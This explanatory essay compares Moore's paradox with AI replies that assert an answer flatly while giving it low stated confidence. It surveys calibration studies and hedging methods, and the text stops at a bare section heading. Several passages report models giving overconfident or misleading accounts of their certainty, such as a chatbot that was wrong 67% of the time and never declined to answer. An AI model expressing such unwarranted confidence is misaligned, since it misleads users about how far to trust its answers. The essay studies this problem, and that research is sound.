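# Flat answers with low stated confidence: Moore's paradox in AI replies

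## What is Moore's paradox, and how can an AI answer resemble it?

Moore's paradox, named after the English philosopher G. E. Moore, is a puzzle about sentences that could be true but are absurd to assert, such as "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". Philosophers use these sentences to work out what a person does in stating something as a fact, and how stating it relates to believing it. An AI language model's reply can resemble these sentences when the model states an answer outright and then rates the same answer as more likely wrong than right.

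Suppose someone asks a model in what year a certain bridge opened. The model gives 35% to 1932, 25% to 1931, 20% to 1930 and 20% to all other years together. So 1932 is the best single answer it has, and 1932 is also probably wrong, since 65% lies elsewhere. Here are four replies the person might get:

- One sentence: "The bridge opened in 1932, but I am only 35% confident that it did."
- Two fields: "The bridge opened in 1932. Confidence: 35%."
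- Bare: "1932. Confidence: 35%."
- Hedged-high: "It may have opened in 1932, but I'm not sure. Confidence: 95%."

The first three pair the most likely year with the correct figure for it. The last has the opposite mismatch. Its cautious wording would suit a 35% guess, but its number is far too high for the example's percentages.

If anything is wrong with the first reply, the fault is not obvious. 1932 is the best single answer on this evidence, and 35% is the right confidence to give it. Moore's sentences are a good comparison because they also join two halves that are each unobjectionable alone.

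### Moore's two sentences

Moore's best-known example came up in an argument about ethics. In Schilpp's *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), a volume of critical essays with Moore's replies, the philosopher Charles Stevenson suggested that a man who calls it right of Brutus to stab Caesar is, among other things, asserting that he approves of the stabbing. Moore answered that the man probably only implies his approval, and he explained "implies" with a plainer case. If Moore says that he went to the pictures last Tuesday, he implies that he believes he went, but he does not assert that he believes it. Whether his claim is true depends only on where he was on Tuesday, and he might have gone and not believe it now. So "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did" could be true, yet Moore thought it a perfectly absurd thing to say.

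He had a second example, which Williams (1996), in *Moorean Absurdities and the Nature of Assertion*, quotes beside the first: "I believe that he has gone out, but he has not". Writing p for any statement, the two versions are:

- "p, but I do not believe that p" (the omissive version, in which a belief is missing)
- "p, but I believe that not-p" (the commissive version, in which the speaker holds the contrary belief)

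Lacking the belief that p is different from believing not-p, though the two are easy to confuse. An agnostic about p, for example, believes neither p nor not-p.

Both versions can be true because one half is about the weather or the cinema and the other is about somebody's beliefs, which are often incomplete or false. Littlejohn points out in *Moore's Paradox and Assertion* that the absurdity disappears with a change of person or tense. It isn't odd to say that Agnes does not know it is raining, but it is. Likewise, a user who has looked the bridge up can say "It opened in 1932, but the model was only 35% confident that it did" without sounding absurd. The model's first reply does sound wrong, even though it concerns the same bridge and the same 35%.

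Moore thought such a sentence sounds wrong because the speaker asserts one thing and implies its opposite. By asserting p, a speaker implies that she believes p, and in the omissive version she then asserts that she does not. Littlejohn finds a separate account in Moore for the commissive version, in which asserting p also implies that the speaker does not believe not-p, and she then asserts that she does believe it. In both versions the conflict is between an assertion and an implication, so the sentence itself is consistent. *Some Paradoxes of Counterprivacy* (1988) traces this view from Moore's *Ethics* of 1912 to a talk in 1944 and finds his vocabulary remarkably stable.

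Moore thought there was nothing mysterious about why making a statement implies that the speaker believes it. In his view, we have all learnt by experience that people who make such statements nearly always believe them, and that lying, though common enough, is "vastly exceptional". On this account, the implication rests on the track record of human speakers. Whether a flat answer from a language model carries the same implication would then depend on what we learn from experience with models, which Moore's argument cannot settle in advance.

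Williams thinks that a claim about how rare lying is makes a weak foundation, because a sceptic can always challenge it. He starts instead from the idea that a speaker who asserts something offers the hearer a reason to believe that he is sincerely telling the truth, though that reason can be defeated. Suppose the hearer accepts this reason when the speaker says "p, but I do not believe that p". She concludes that he believes p, because she thinks he is sincere about the first half, and that he does not believe p, because she thinks the second half is true. She therefore has to contradict herself to believe him. If he says "p, but I believe that not-p", she can avoid contradiction only by concluding that he believes both p and not-p, which would make him irrational. In both cases, the reason he offers for believing him is worthless.

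He adds that the problem also arises without speech. Someone who silently believed "p, but I do not believe that p" would believe p, which would make the second half false. The thought can be true, and a person can perhaps have it, but it cannot be true while she has it. Littlejohn counts the silent case against Moore, whose explanation depends on assertion and so does not cover silent belief. That objection seems right, though it does not refute Moore's explanation of the spoken case. For AI replies, the spoken case is the easier starting point, because the text is on the screen whatever one thinks about a model's beliefs.

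### Wittgenstein's reformulation

Ludwig Wittgenstein heard Moore's 1944 talk at the Cambridge Moral Sciences Club and wrote him an excited letter about it. He later put the puzzle in a different form, which McGinn (2011), in *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox*, takes to be the version that really interested him. When a person asserts "I believe it is raining", she is normally doing much the same as when she asserts "It is raining". But supposing that she believes it is raining is quite different from supposing that it is raining, because only the second is about the weather. The past tense works like the supposition, since "I believed then that it was going to rain" leaves open whether it did. So "I believe" appears to have one use in present-tense assertions and another everywhere else.

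Moore and Wittgenstein disagree about what "I believe" reports. Moore treats it as a description of the speaker's state of mind, a separate subject from the rain. Wittgenstein denies that it normally works this way. *Moore's Paradox and First-Person Authority* quotes a manuscript remark in which he gives his reason. Suppose "I believe it's going to rain" meant only that saying the sentence to oneself produces a feeling of assurance. Then a person could add "and it's not going to rain" without absurdity, just as she could report a tingle in her knee and also give the forecast. Since she can't, the first sentence must be at least partly about the rain.

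The number in a model's reply can also be read in two ways. "Confidence: 35%" might be a measurement of the model, whereas "1932" is a claim about the bridge. In that case, the answer can be correct even though the measurement is low. Or the number might be a second, more cautious claim about the bridge, that 1932 has about a one-in-three chance of being right. The reply would then answer the same question twice, first flatly and then doubtfully, and so resemble Moore's sentences much more closely.

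### From belief to degrees of confidence

Moore's sentences are about belief, which a person either has or lacks. Comparing them with a model's reply takes some intermediate steps, because the reply gives confidence as a percentage.

The paradox also has a version that replaces belief with knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson finds "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" just as odd as the version with "believe". Littlejohn gives an example that replaces knowledge with certainty: "Agnes just left the flat, but I'm not certain that she did". Certainty seems to require more than knowledge, since a person who has said that she knows something can add that she is certain of it without repeating herself. "I am 35% confident" is close to "I am not certain", but the two are not equivalent. A speaker who is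 99% confident may truthfully say she is not quite certain, while one who is 35% confident also thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

People commonly avoid this problem by hedging, which means weakening a statement with a word or phrase like "probably", "might" or "I believe". In an example from Moore, someone is asked whether a friend has left for his holidays and replies that he believes the friend is still in London but is not quite sure. Moore used the exchange to show that people constantly distinguish merely believing from being sure. Without "I believe", the reply becomes "He is still in London, but I am not quite sure", which is noticeably worse.

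People can say "I believe it is raining" to avoid fully committing themselves to rain, but then it is hard to explain why "It is not raining, but I believe it is" sounds like a contradiction. Lauer's solution, in *'I believe' in a ranking-theoretic analysis of 'believe'*, is that belief comes in degrees. "It might be raining" commits a speaker to very little (she can add that it might not be), "I believe it is raining" commits her to more, and "It is raining" commits her to more still.

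The simplest numerical model uses credence, a speaker's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Suppose that saying "I believe p" requires a credence above some threshold greater than 0.5, and that flatly saying "p" requires a credence above a higher threshold. The bridge answer, at 0.35, then falls short of both. Lauer considers this model but rejects it because it allows a person to believe each of two claims without believing both together. For example, someone who is 75% confident of each of two independent claims is only about 56% confident of the pair, so with a threshold of 70% she would believe each claim but not the pair. He prefers a scale on which a pair of claims ranks as high as the lower-ranked of the two. These ranks are not probabilities, so a figure like 35% can't be translated directly into a rank.

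On the rough model, an AI that is 35% confident that the bridge opened in 1932 does not believe it, so its reply resembles the omissive version of Moore's paradox. The reply also resembles the commissive version only if 65% confidence is enough for believing that the bridge did not open in 1932. It would be enough if belief only required being more confident than not, but Littlejohn calls that a very silly view of belief, and on a stricter standard the AI believes neither claim. Some philosophers instead allow a person to believe the most likely of several answers while thinking it probably false. For them, 35% might be enough for the AI to believe that the bridge opened in 1932, and its reply would then bear little resemblance to Moore's paradox.

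### What can disagree in a reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines asserting as the act of claiming that something is the case. Competent speakers recognise an assertion by surface signs such as the indicative mood. "The bridge opened in 1932" has those signs and no hedge, so it is a flat assertion. The bare answer "1932" has hardly any of them, and it may be an assertion or a guess depending on how the question was worded. A flat assertion with a low confidence number is a flat-low answer, and a hedged statement with a high confidence number is a hedged-high answer.

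People who say that a model "sounds sure" or "is sure" may mean any of three things. Wording strength is how certain the answer's words sound. Stated confidence is the number or point on a scale that the model gives when it rates its own answer. Internal confidence is an estimate that researchers make without relying on what the model says about itself. A language model writes piece by piece and computes a probability for every possible next piece, so researchers with access to those probabilities can see how much went to "1932". They can also ask the model the same question a hundred times and count how often it answers 1932, which would be about 35 times if the samples followed the example's percentages.

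The model generates the characters "35%" the same way it generates any other text, rather than automatically reading the number from its internal probabilities. The stated number may therefore not match those probabilities, and either may not match how confident the wording sounds. How often these mismatches occur has to be measured.

The number usually appears because somebody asked for it. A typical test prompt tells the model to give the year, then state from 0 to 100 how confident it is that the year is correct. Since the answer field holds only one year, a model with the percentages above has hardly any way to follow the instruction honestly except to write 1932 and then 35. A prompt that asked for a probability for each year would get the same information without a flat answer or anything that sounds like Moore's paradox. The prompt's designer is therefore at least partly responsible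 for the two-field and bare replies. It is harder to say that of the one-sentence reply, because the model itself joins the two halves with "but".

This leaves three questions open. Is a flat-low answer incoherent, with halves that conflict like those of Moore's sentence, or is it merely an odd way to talk? Does it break a rule of assertion, such as the rule to assert only what one knows? And if the person asking about the bridge has to rely on one half of the reply, is the model's real report the "1932" or the "35%"?

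## How often do a model's wording and its stated confidence disagree?

A model's wording and its stated confidence often disagree. In the clearest comparison so far, the stated confidence was far higher than the wording implied. On that evidence, hedged answers with high stated confidence are common, while flat answers with low stated confidence, which resemble Moore's sentence, may be fairly rare. But none of the researchers counted flat answers with low stated confidence, so their rarity is inferred from figures collected for other purposes.

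A reply's wording can disagree with its stated confidence or with the model's internal confidence, and these two disagreements are easy to confuse. Suppose a model names 1932 in 35 of 100 repeated samples, then replies "The bridge opened in 1932. Confidence: 95%." The wording and the number fit each other well enough, but both overstate what the samples support. If the reply is "The bridge opened in 1932. Confidence: 35%", the number matches the samples, but the flat sentence matches neither. Most research compares wording with internal confidence, because ordinary replies don't include a number. The comparison with Moore's paradox depends on disagreement between wording and stated confidence, for which there is much less evidence.

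### Hedges, refusals and scores on the same stories

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, about 450 short stories in three different ways. In a typical story, someone has hidden a stamp in a yellow, white or black case, and the question is whether it is in the yellow one. The stamp must be there if the story rules out both other cases, but it only might be there if the story rules out just the black one. Of the 450 stories, 150 settle the question and 300 leave it open.

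With one prompt, the model had to finish a sentence beginning "The stamp", choosing between "is" and something like "might be". Another prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the story did not determine the answer. With the last, the model gave only a score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). A second model, Claude Haiku, sorted the finished sentences into certain and uncertain, and the researchers treated any score below 5 as uncertain.

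The model was consistently certain under all three prompts when the story settled the question. When the story left it open, the model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases with the sentence prompt, 27% with the "I don't know" prompt and 80% with the score prompt. This spread is large for one model on one set of stories, especially since a score of 4 was enough to count as uncertain.

Mazzaccara and colleagues do not report whether the three agreed story by story, but their totals set some limits. Of the 300 open stories, the model hedged correctly in 206 and gave the top score of 5 in 241. Those add up to 447, so at least 147 stories, nearly half, must have shown the hedged-high pattern, with a hedge under one prompt and a 5 under another. The model wrongly gave a flat answer in only 33 of the open stories (34 by another count in the same paper), so the opposite pattern, a flat answer with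 a score below 5, could have occurred in at most about one in nine and possibly in none.

The two parts of each pair come from separate prompts, so the mismatch does not occur within a single reply. In the scoring prompt, the model gives its score without first writing an answer, so it is rating its confidence in an answer it has not stated. It could give a 5 because it is certain that the story leaves the question open. Part of the 80% may therefore reflect an unclear question, but the study can't show how much.

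The researchers also looked inside the model to see whether the three ways of expressing uncertainty share a mechanism. They used transcoders, tools that re-describe a network's activity as a large number of separate features, many of which people can label. They found no dedicated certainty features that pushed the model towards "is". Certainty was the default, supported by many features that were active in both kinds of story. Uncertainty depended on a small, separate group of features. When Mazzaccara and colleagues switched off the top 20 features in that group, the model stopped hedging altogether on stories where it had hedged correctly. Switching off random features made no difference.

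They then strengthened the same 20 features on the stories the model had got wrong:

| How the model expressed certainty | Wrongly certain replies | Replies corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence ("is" or "might be") | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, these features generalise across all three settings. The figures support that for hedging and, to a lesser degree, for "I don't know". They don't support it for the score, where the model gave a score of 5 an average probability of 0.95 and the extra push barely changed that. The wording and the score may depend on partly different mechanisms, or on a shared one whose effect on the score is too weak to see when a 5 is that likely. One corrected reply in 241 is too little evidence to tell which.

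The rates are also specific to the set-up. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and the researchers ran it with step-by-step reasoning turned off. It handled only 64% of the open stories correctly when they were translated into Chinese and 44% in Italian, so the 14% rate for flat wording applies only to English.

### Comparing hedges with numerical scores

Sorting sentences into certain and uncertain is too crude for comparing wording with a percentage, so researchers need a number for the wording too. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings to get one in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of the sentences, and paid online workers to rate how confident each one sounded from 0 to 100, ignoring whether it was true. Each sentence got five ratings. The researchers discarded ratings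 far from the average for the sentence's confidence level, then kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

In one example, an answer with "I'm positive that" averaged 90, one with "I would say" averaged 62, and one with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55. A flat assertion about where two people first met averaged 78, so its readers did not take the absence of a hedge as a claim of complete certainty.

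Tao and colleagues then trained a small model to predict such ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 with a prompt from earlier research. The test sentences were ones on which several raters had roughly agreed, so the 7-point error is somewhat lower than it would be for sentences in general.

With this tool they compared wording and numbers across a range of 2025 models. One prompt asked for a one-sentence answer. Another added an instruction to hedge if uncertain, and a third asked for an answer together with a score from 0 to 100. They judged each method against whether the answers were correct, using two measures. Calibration error groups answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the differences, so 0 is best. AUROC is the chance that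 a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, some of the results were as follows, with calibration error first and AUROC second:

| Model | Plain wording | Wording, told to hedge | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 |
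| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.64 |

GPT-5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, but its wording hardly did. The reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt asked for hedges. Wording and stated confidence therefore can't have risen and fallen together in either model, although the table doesn't show how often they disagreed on a particular question. The results also don't show that either one is generally a better guide to whether an answer is right.

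The calibration figures exclude replies where the model declined to answer. If the instruction to hedge also led Claude Sonnet 4 to decline more of the hardest questions, some of its improvement would come from answering easier questions.

The third prompt is the relevant one for flat-low answers because it asked for a full sentence in one field and a score in another, the same format as the reply about the bridge. Tao and colleagues compared these scores with accuracy. They could also have used their wording tool to rate the sentence beside each score, and subtracting one from the other would have given a rate of flat-low answers. They do not report that comparison.

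### An earlier comparison of explanations and scores

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) came closer to measuring both the wording and the stated confidence of a single reply. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain whether political claims already judged by the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true, and then to give each claim a score. The paper calls the result "internal certainty", but it is stated confidence, because the model wrote the number itself and the researchers only rescaled it to fit the observed share of true claims.

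To measure assertiveness in wording, they had 14 people rate 800 texts, from newspaper comments to scientific findings, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then trained a version of GPT-4o on these ratings, and it predicted them with less than half the error of earlier tools. Its ratings of the explanations correlated only weakly with the scores (0.3, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the explanations identically).

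The researchers also checked the tool against 467 people in the United States, who rated explanations in three versions: the original, a more assertive rewrite and a less assertive one. The tool's ratings correlated with people's at 0.59. The model's scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.15 across all three versions. The originals alone are a fairer test, because the researchers deliberately changed the tone of the rewrites, but the correlation there was still weak, at 0.19.

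The score appears to be the probability that the claim is true, not the model's confidence in its verdict, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks that words and numbers disagree. One of the paper's examples of a mismatch is an explanation, scored 0.03, of a claim that insured people in Florida pay about $2,000 per hospital stay to cover the uninsured. The explanation sounds fairly assertive and criticises the figure. If 0.03 is the probability that the claim is true, the model gave a 97% chance that it was false, and the firm tone was appropriate. In the bridge example, the same mistake would be to count "The bridge did not open in 1850" as a mismatch because the model gives 1850 a probability of 1%.

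Ghafouri and colleagues looked into cases where an explanation firmly states that there isn't enough information, and they report that the model was still over-assertive. This check doesn't cover confident denials. They also acknowledge that a correlation doesn't measure the level of assertiveness, since a model's wording could follow its scores perfectly and still be too bold throughout. The study is useful for its method of rating assertiveness, but it doesn't give a rate of flat answers with low stated confidence.

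### Why the words and the number come apart

Prompts are the best-supported cause of flat wording. Prompting a model for one short, complete sentence encourages a flat assertion. In the table above, an instruction to hedge cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20, so much of that model's flat wording came from the prompt. The same instruction barely changed GPT-5's error, so prompts can't be the whole explanation.

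A prompt that forbids abstention, like the bridge prompt with room for only one year, should have a stronger effect, but none of these studies compared such a prompt with the same prompt with "I don't know" allowed. Even when Mazzaccara and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to say "I don't know" where appropriate, it still gave a definite answer in 27% of the open stories.

Another likely cause is that many tests ask for the answer and the confidence score in separate steps, which can create a disagreement that isn't in any single reply. In the bridge example, a model might answer 1932 in one run and 1931, with 25% confidence, in the next. A researcher who compared the first run's wording with the second run's score would record a mismatch, even though the two refer to different years. Mazzaccara and colleagues avoided random variation by always taking the model's most probable output, but their scoring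 prompt still didn't include a stated answer for the model to score. None of these studies tested this cause directly by running the same model on the same questions, with the answer and score requested together and then separately.

Training may also reward decisive sentences. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, who found that human raters give assertiveness too much weight relative to factual accuracy. Developers use such ratings to train models. If raters prefer firm sentences and rarely see a confidence score, training could make the sentences firmer without changing the scores, which would produce more flat-low answers. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is about what raters prefer. To show the effect, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training. Mazzaccara and colleagues' finding that certainty is the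 default in Qwen3-4B fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the default coming from the text the model first learned from.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, lists biases in the training data and the conversational context as further influences. It also describes how strongly models can default to flat answers. In a test for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

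Stated numbers bunch near the top of the scale. Qwen3-4B's tendency to give a score of 5 is the clearest case. Llama 4 Scout's calibration error of 0.81 for its stated numbers also suggests this, because an error that large on hard questions is hardly possible unless the model gives high scores to answers that are mostly wrong. This bunching makes flat-low answers rarer, and it makes hedged-high answers more common when a prompt leads a model to hedge.

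A prompt that demands a single answer should produce many flat answers with low stated confidence from a model whose stated confidence varies widely, while a prompt that encourages hedging should produce many hedged answers with high stated confidence from a model that nearly always gives its confidence as 95. A rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with another.

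### Does training or rewriting close the gap?

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to match their wording to their internal confidence, using a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. For each training question, they drew ten answers from the model and estimated its confidence in an answer from the share of the other samples that did not contradict it. They then chose a hedge from a fixed table, such as "somewhat doubtful" for confidence between 30% and 40% or "certain" for confidence above 90%. They used another model to work the hedge into the sentence and trained the original model on the results.

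A reply's score is 1 − |D − C|, where D is how certain its wording sounds, from 0 to 1, and C is the model's internal confidence. If C is 0.35, a flat "The bridge opened in 1932" has a D of about 1 and scores about 0.35, while "It is somewhat doubtful that the bridge opened in 1932" scores close to 1. The overall score averages replies within each band of confidence and then averages the bands, so a model that always sounds certain ends up near 0.5 however often its internal confidence is high.

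On short factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo2 scored 0.52 before training for how well its wording matched its internal confidence. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and the training raised it to 0.78. Two other models improved from about 0.52 to 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy on the same questions fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. The scores also improved on two other sets of questions.

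Some of the resulting sentences are odd, however. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. That fairly describes a best guess with low support, but as an answer to "who?" it is close to a denial. About a third of the model's replies described the answer as "impossible", because the table assigns that word to any confidence up to 10%. An answer with a 5% chance of being right isn't impossible, so the scoring method rewards a false description in these cases.

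The researchers also tried leaving the answer unchanged and adding the hedge in a new sentence. The bridge example would become "The bridge opened in 1932. It is somewhat doubtful." Like a flat-low answer, this makes a flat assertion and then states low confidence, but in words rather than as a percentage. OLMo2 still scored 0.73 with this version. The score compares overall wording strength with internal confidence, so it can be high even when the two halves of a reply conflict.

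Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite a model's replies without changing the model. They first estimate the model's confidence from its wording, from token probabilities or from agreement among 20 samples. Using questions with known answers, they fit a curve that converts this estimate into the share of answers that are correct. They then take the five expressions closest to that share from a list of hedges with known ratings and give them to another model, which rewrites the reply.

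Readers differ over how confident a phrase sounds, so the method represents each hedge by the spread of its ratings as well as their average. The researchers also measure how much a reader would have to revise that spread after learning whether the answer was right, and they give more weight to phrases on which readers agree. A wrong answer therefore gets a heavier penalty if nearly everyone finds its wording confident than if readers disagree about the wording. The researchers call a low penalty "faithfulness", a word that Eikema and colleagues use for a match between wording and internal confidence.

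Across five open models, rewriting based on agreement among samples reduced calibration error by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. It also did better than prompting the model to hedge. The experiment used three language models in place of human readers, although the researchers checked them against the human ratings from Tao and colleagues.

Neither method is designed to make wording agree with a stated number. Eikema and colleagues fit the wording to the model's own samples, and Yeh and colleagues fit it to accuracy. Suppose that answers with 35% agreement turn out to be right only 20% of the time. Wording fitted to accuracy should then sound 20% confident, and if the model still added "Confidence: 35%", the reply would have a new, smaller mismatch. The obvious remedy is to train the words and the number on the same target. Eikema and colleagues did part of this by training a separate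 version of OLMo2 to predict its internal confidence as a number, through an added component instead of in text. It scored 0.81, slightly better than the version with hedges, but they did not combine the hedges and the number in a single reply.

### A check that a reader can run

Anyone with a few hundred two-field replies can estimate how often the wording and the stated confidence disagree. A rater scores how confident each answer sounds from 0 to 100 with the numbers hidden, because someone who has just seen "35%" may hear doubt in a sentence that contains none. A tool like the one from Tao and colleagues can do the scoring instead. In a one-sentence reply, the rater scores only the part before "but I am only 35% confident". Bare answers like "1932" are excluded because they have no wording to rate. The gap for each reply is the wording rating minus the stated confidence.

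Here are five invented replies about the bridge, with ratings borrowed from similar sentences in Tao and colleagues' examples:

| Answer | Wording | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | 78 | 35 | +43 |
| "I would say it opened in 1932." | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 1932." | 55 | 95 | −40 |
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | 78 | 95 | −17 |
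| "I'm positive that it opened in 1932." | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A cutoff of 30 points is reasonable. The five ratings of a single sentence in those examples differ by up to 20 points, so smaller gaps may only reflect differences between raters. A flat assertion with a stated confidence of 100% also has a gap of −22, and it shouldn't count as hedged. With this cutoff, the table has one flat-low answer and one hedged-high answer. The two counts need to stay separate because the average gap is only about −2, which would make the wording and the stated confidence seem to agree.

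The fourth reply passes, but it may still be badly overconfident. Comparing it with the model's internal confidence would show whether it is, and 20 or more repeated samples should be enough to estimate that confidence. If 35% of the samples give the answer 1932, the wording is 43 points too high and the stated number is 60 points too high, even though the two roughly agree.

It also helps to report flat-low answers as a share of replies with low stated confidence, as well as a share of all replies. A flat sentence rated 78 crosses the cutoff only if the stated confidence is 48% or less. A model that states confidence that low in 4 of 200 replies can have a flat-low rate of at most 2% of all replies, even if all four are flat.

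## Is "p, but I am only 35% confident" a contradiction?

"The bridge opened in 1932, but I am only 35% confident that it did" is not a contradiction, and a speaker can think it without breaking the rules of probability. But a speaker who knows how confident she is can be at most 35% confident that the whole sentence is true. If belief requires more confidence than that, she can't believe what she is saying.

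People who call such a reply incoherent may mean that its halves can't both be true, that the speaker's degrees of confidence break the probability axioms, or that the sentence is absurd to think or say. The first two charges fail. The third is harder to assess because philosophers disagree about whether the absurdity comes from the thought or from saying it.

### Truth and probability

"The bridge opened in 1932, but I am only 35% confident" is not a contradiction, because the first part is about the bridge and the second is about the speaker's confidence, and both can be true. The whole sentence is true if the bridge did open in 1932 and the speaker's credence is 0.35, as when someone makes an unsure guess that turns out to be right.

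The probability axioms require her credences in a claim and its denial to add up to 1, and hers do, at 0.35 and 0.65. The axioms don't restrict which sentences she can utter. To show that she breaks them, a critic would have to add that a flat "1932" expresses a high credence, perhaps 0.9, so that her reply expresses credences of both 0.9 and 0.35 in the same claim. People may well hear flat statements that way, as the ratings from Tao and colleagues suggest, but this concerns what assertions convey, and her actual credences would still be consistent.

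Littlejohn describes a dissenting view from the philosopher Gillies, who holds that Moore's omissive sentence is inconsistent. In Gillies's account, the people in a conversation keep track of which possibilities are still open. "It is raining" rules out every possibility in which it is dry. If "I don't believe that it is raining" means that some of those possibilities are still open, a hearer would have to both rule them out and leave them open. The inconsistency therefore depends on treating a report about the speaker as a claim about what might be the case.

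### Supposing that the sentence is true

One way to check whether these are the same is to ask people to suppose them. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, points out that "Suppose it is raining and I do not know that it is raining" is a perfectly good request, while "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" is barely intelligible. "Probably" and "likely" behave like "might". His examples concern knowledge rather than confidence, but the test carries over easily to the bridge:

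| "Suppose the bridge opened in 1932 and ..." | Result |
|---|---|
| "... I do not know that it did" | Acceptable |
| "... I am only 35% confident that it did" | Acceptable |
| "... it might not have" | Unacceptable |
| "... it probably did not" | Unacceptable |

The same contrast appears after "if". A speaker can sensibly begin a sentence with "If it is raining and I do not know it". But Yalcin finds "If it is raining and it might not be raining, then it is raining" unintelligible, even though it should be trivially true because its conclusion repeats part of its condition.

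Moore's sentence describes a situation that is easy to imagine, while the "might" sentence doesn't seem to describe any situation. Ordinary logic has trouble explaining this difference. If "it is not raining" and "it might be raining" can be true together, people should be able to suppose that they are. If the two can't be true together, then "it might be raining" entails that it is raining, which is absurd. Yalcin proposes that "might" requires a body of information to leave a possibility open, rather than describing anybody's evidence. No body of information can both rule out rain and leave it open. Other philosophers explain the contrast while keeping the orthodox view that "might" describes what somebody knows.

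The test counts against the idea that "I am only 35% confident that it did" means "it probably did not". If they meant the same thing, anyone who could suppose one could suppose the other. But Wittgenstein's point about "I believe" limits what the test can show, because a phrase may describe the speaker in a supposition and do something else in an assertion. Someone who answers a question about a bridge with "I'm only 35% confident" may be warning the listener about the bridge as well as describing herself.

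A prompt's designer can also change what kind of conflict a reply contains by renaming the field that holds the number. "Confidence: 35%" reads naturally as a report about the model. "Probability that it opened in 1932: 35%" is closer to "it probably did not", so after a flat answer of "1932" it comes nearer to a real contradiction.

The two kinds of sentence also differ in what a person can believe. In an example from *Believing Epistemic Contradictions*, a burglar named Ari has watched a house for hours and believes it is empty, but accepts that it might not be. Both beliefs are reasonable, yet "Ari believes the house is empty and might not be empty" makes her sound confused. The paper explains that a person believes a claim when she gives high credence to the result of updating her information with it, and no information can be coherently updated with "empty and might not be empty". By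 contrast, Louise, who holds a lottery ticket, can believe that her ticket will lose and that she doesn't know it will. Her belief is partly about herself, and claims about oneself can have ordinary probabilities, so we can work out how confident a speaker can be in the reply about the bridge.

### How confident can a speaker be in the whole sentence?

Let x be the speaker's credence in p, and let S be the sentence "p, and my credence in p is at most t". In the bridge example, p is the claim that the bridge opened in 1932, and t is 0.35. Suppose the speaker is certain of the value of x.

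- If x is t or less, she is certain that the part about her credence is true. Her credence in S is then the same as her credence in p, which is x.
- If x is greater than t, she is certain that the part about her credence is false. Her credence in S is then 0.

So her credence in S never exceeds t. With t at 0.35, she must think her own sentence more likely false than true.

Suppose a speaker is exactly 35% confident that the bridge opened in 1932. For her, S ("The bridge opened in 1932, but I am only 35% confident") is as likely to be true as a plain "The bridge opened in 1932", and both are probably false. However, no discovery about the bridge could make S believable to her. If she finds a dated photograph of the opening and her credence in 1932 rises to 0.9, the plain statement becomes believable, but her credence in S drops to 0 because she is no longer only 35% confident.

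Moore's omissive sentence becomes false as soon as somebody believes it. Williams (2013), in *Moore's Paradox and the Priority of Belief Thesis*, calls such a belief self-falsifying and thinks it is irrational if the person can reasonably be expected to notice this. But S can still be true when the speaker has a credence of 0.35 in it. A thought that resembles Moore's can therefore be a reasonable guess, as long as the person gives it a low credence.

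The limit need not rule out belief when t is high. A speaker can be 95% confident of "p, but I am at most 95% confident that p", which is enough for belief on many accounts. Yet "Agnes just left the flat, but I'm not certain that she did" still sounds wrong, so the limit can't be the only reason such sentences sound odd.

Littlejohn sets out a related argument by the philosopher Douven, which is about full belief and needs less self-knowledge. It uses three rules:

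- Someone who rationally believes a conjunction rationally believes each part of it.
- Someone who rationally believes a claim is more confident of it than of its denial.
- Someone who rationally believes p is at least as confident that she believes p as that she does not.

Suppose a person rationally believed "p, but I do not believe that p". She would rationally believe that she lacks the belief that p, so she would have to be more confident that she lacks it than that she has it. But she would also rationally believe p, so she would have to be at least as confident that she has the belief as that she lacks it, which contradicts the first requirement. Douven assumes only that someone who rationally believes p doesn't think she probably lacks that belief, not that people know exactly what they believe.

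### When the speaker is wrong about her own confidence

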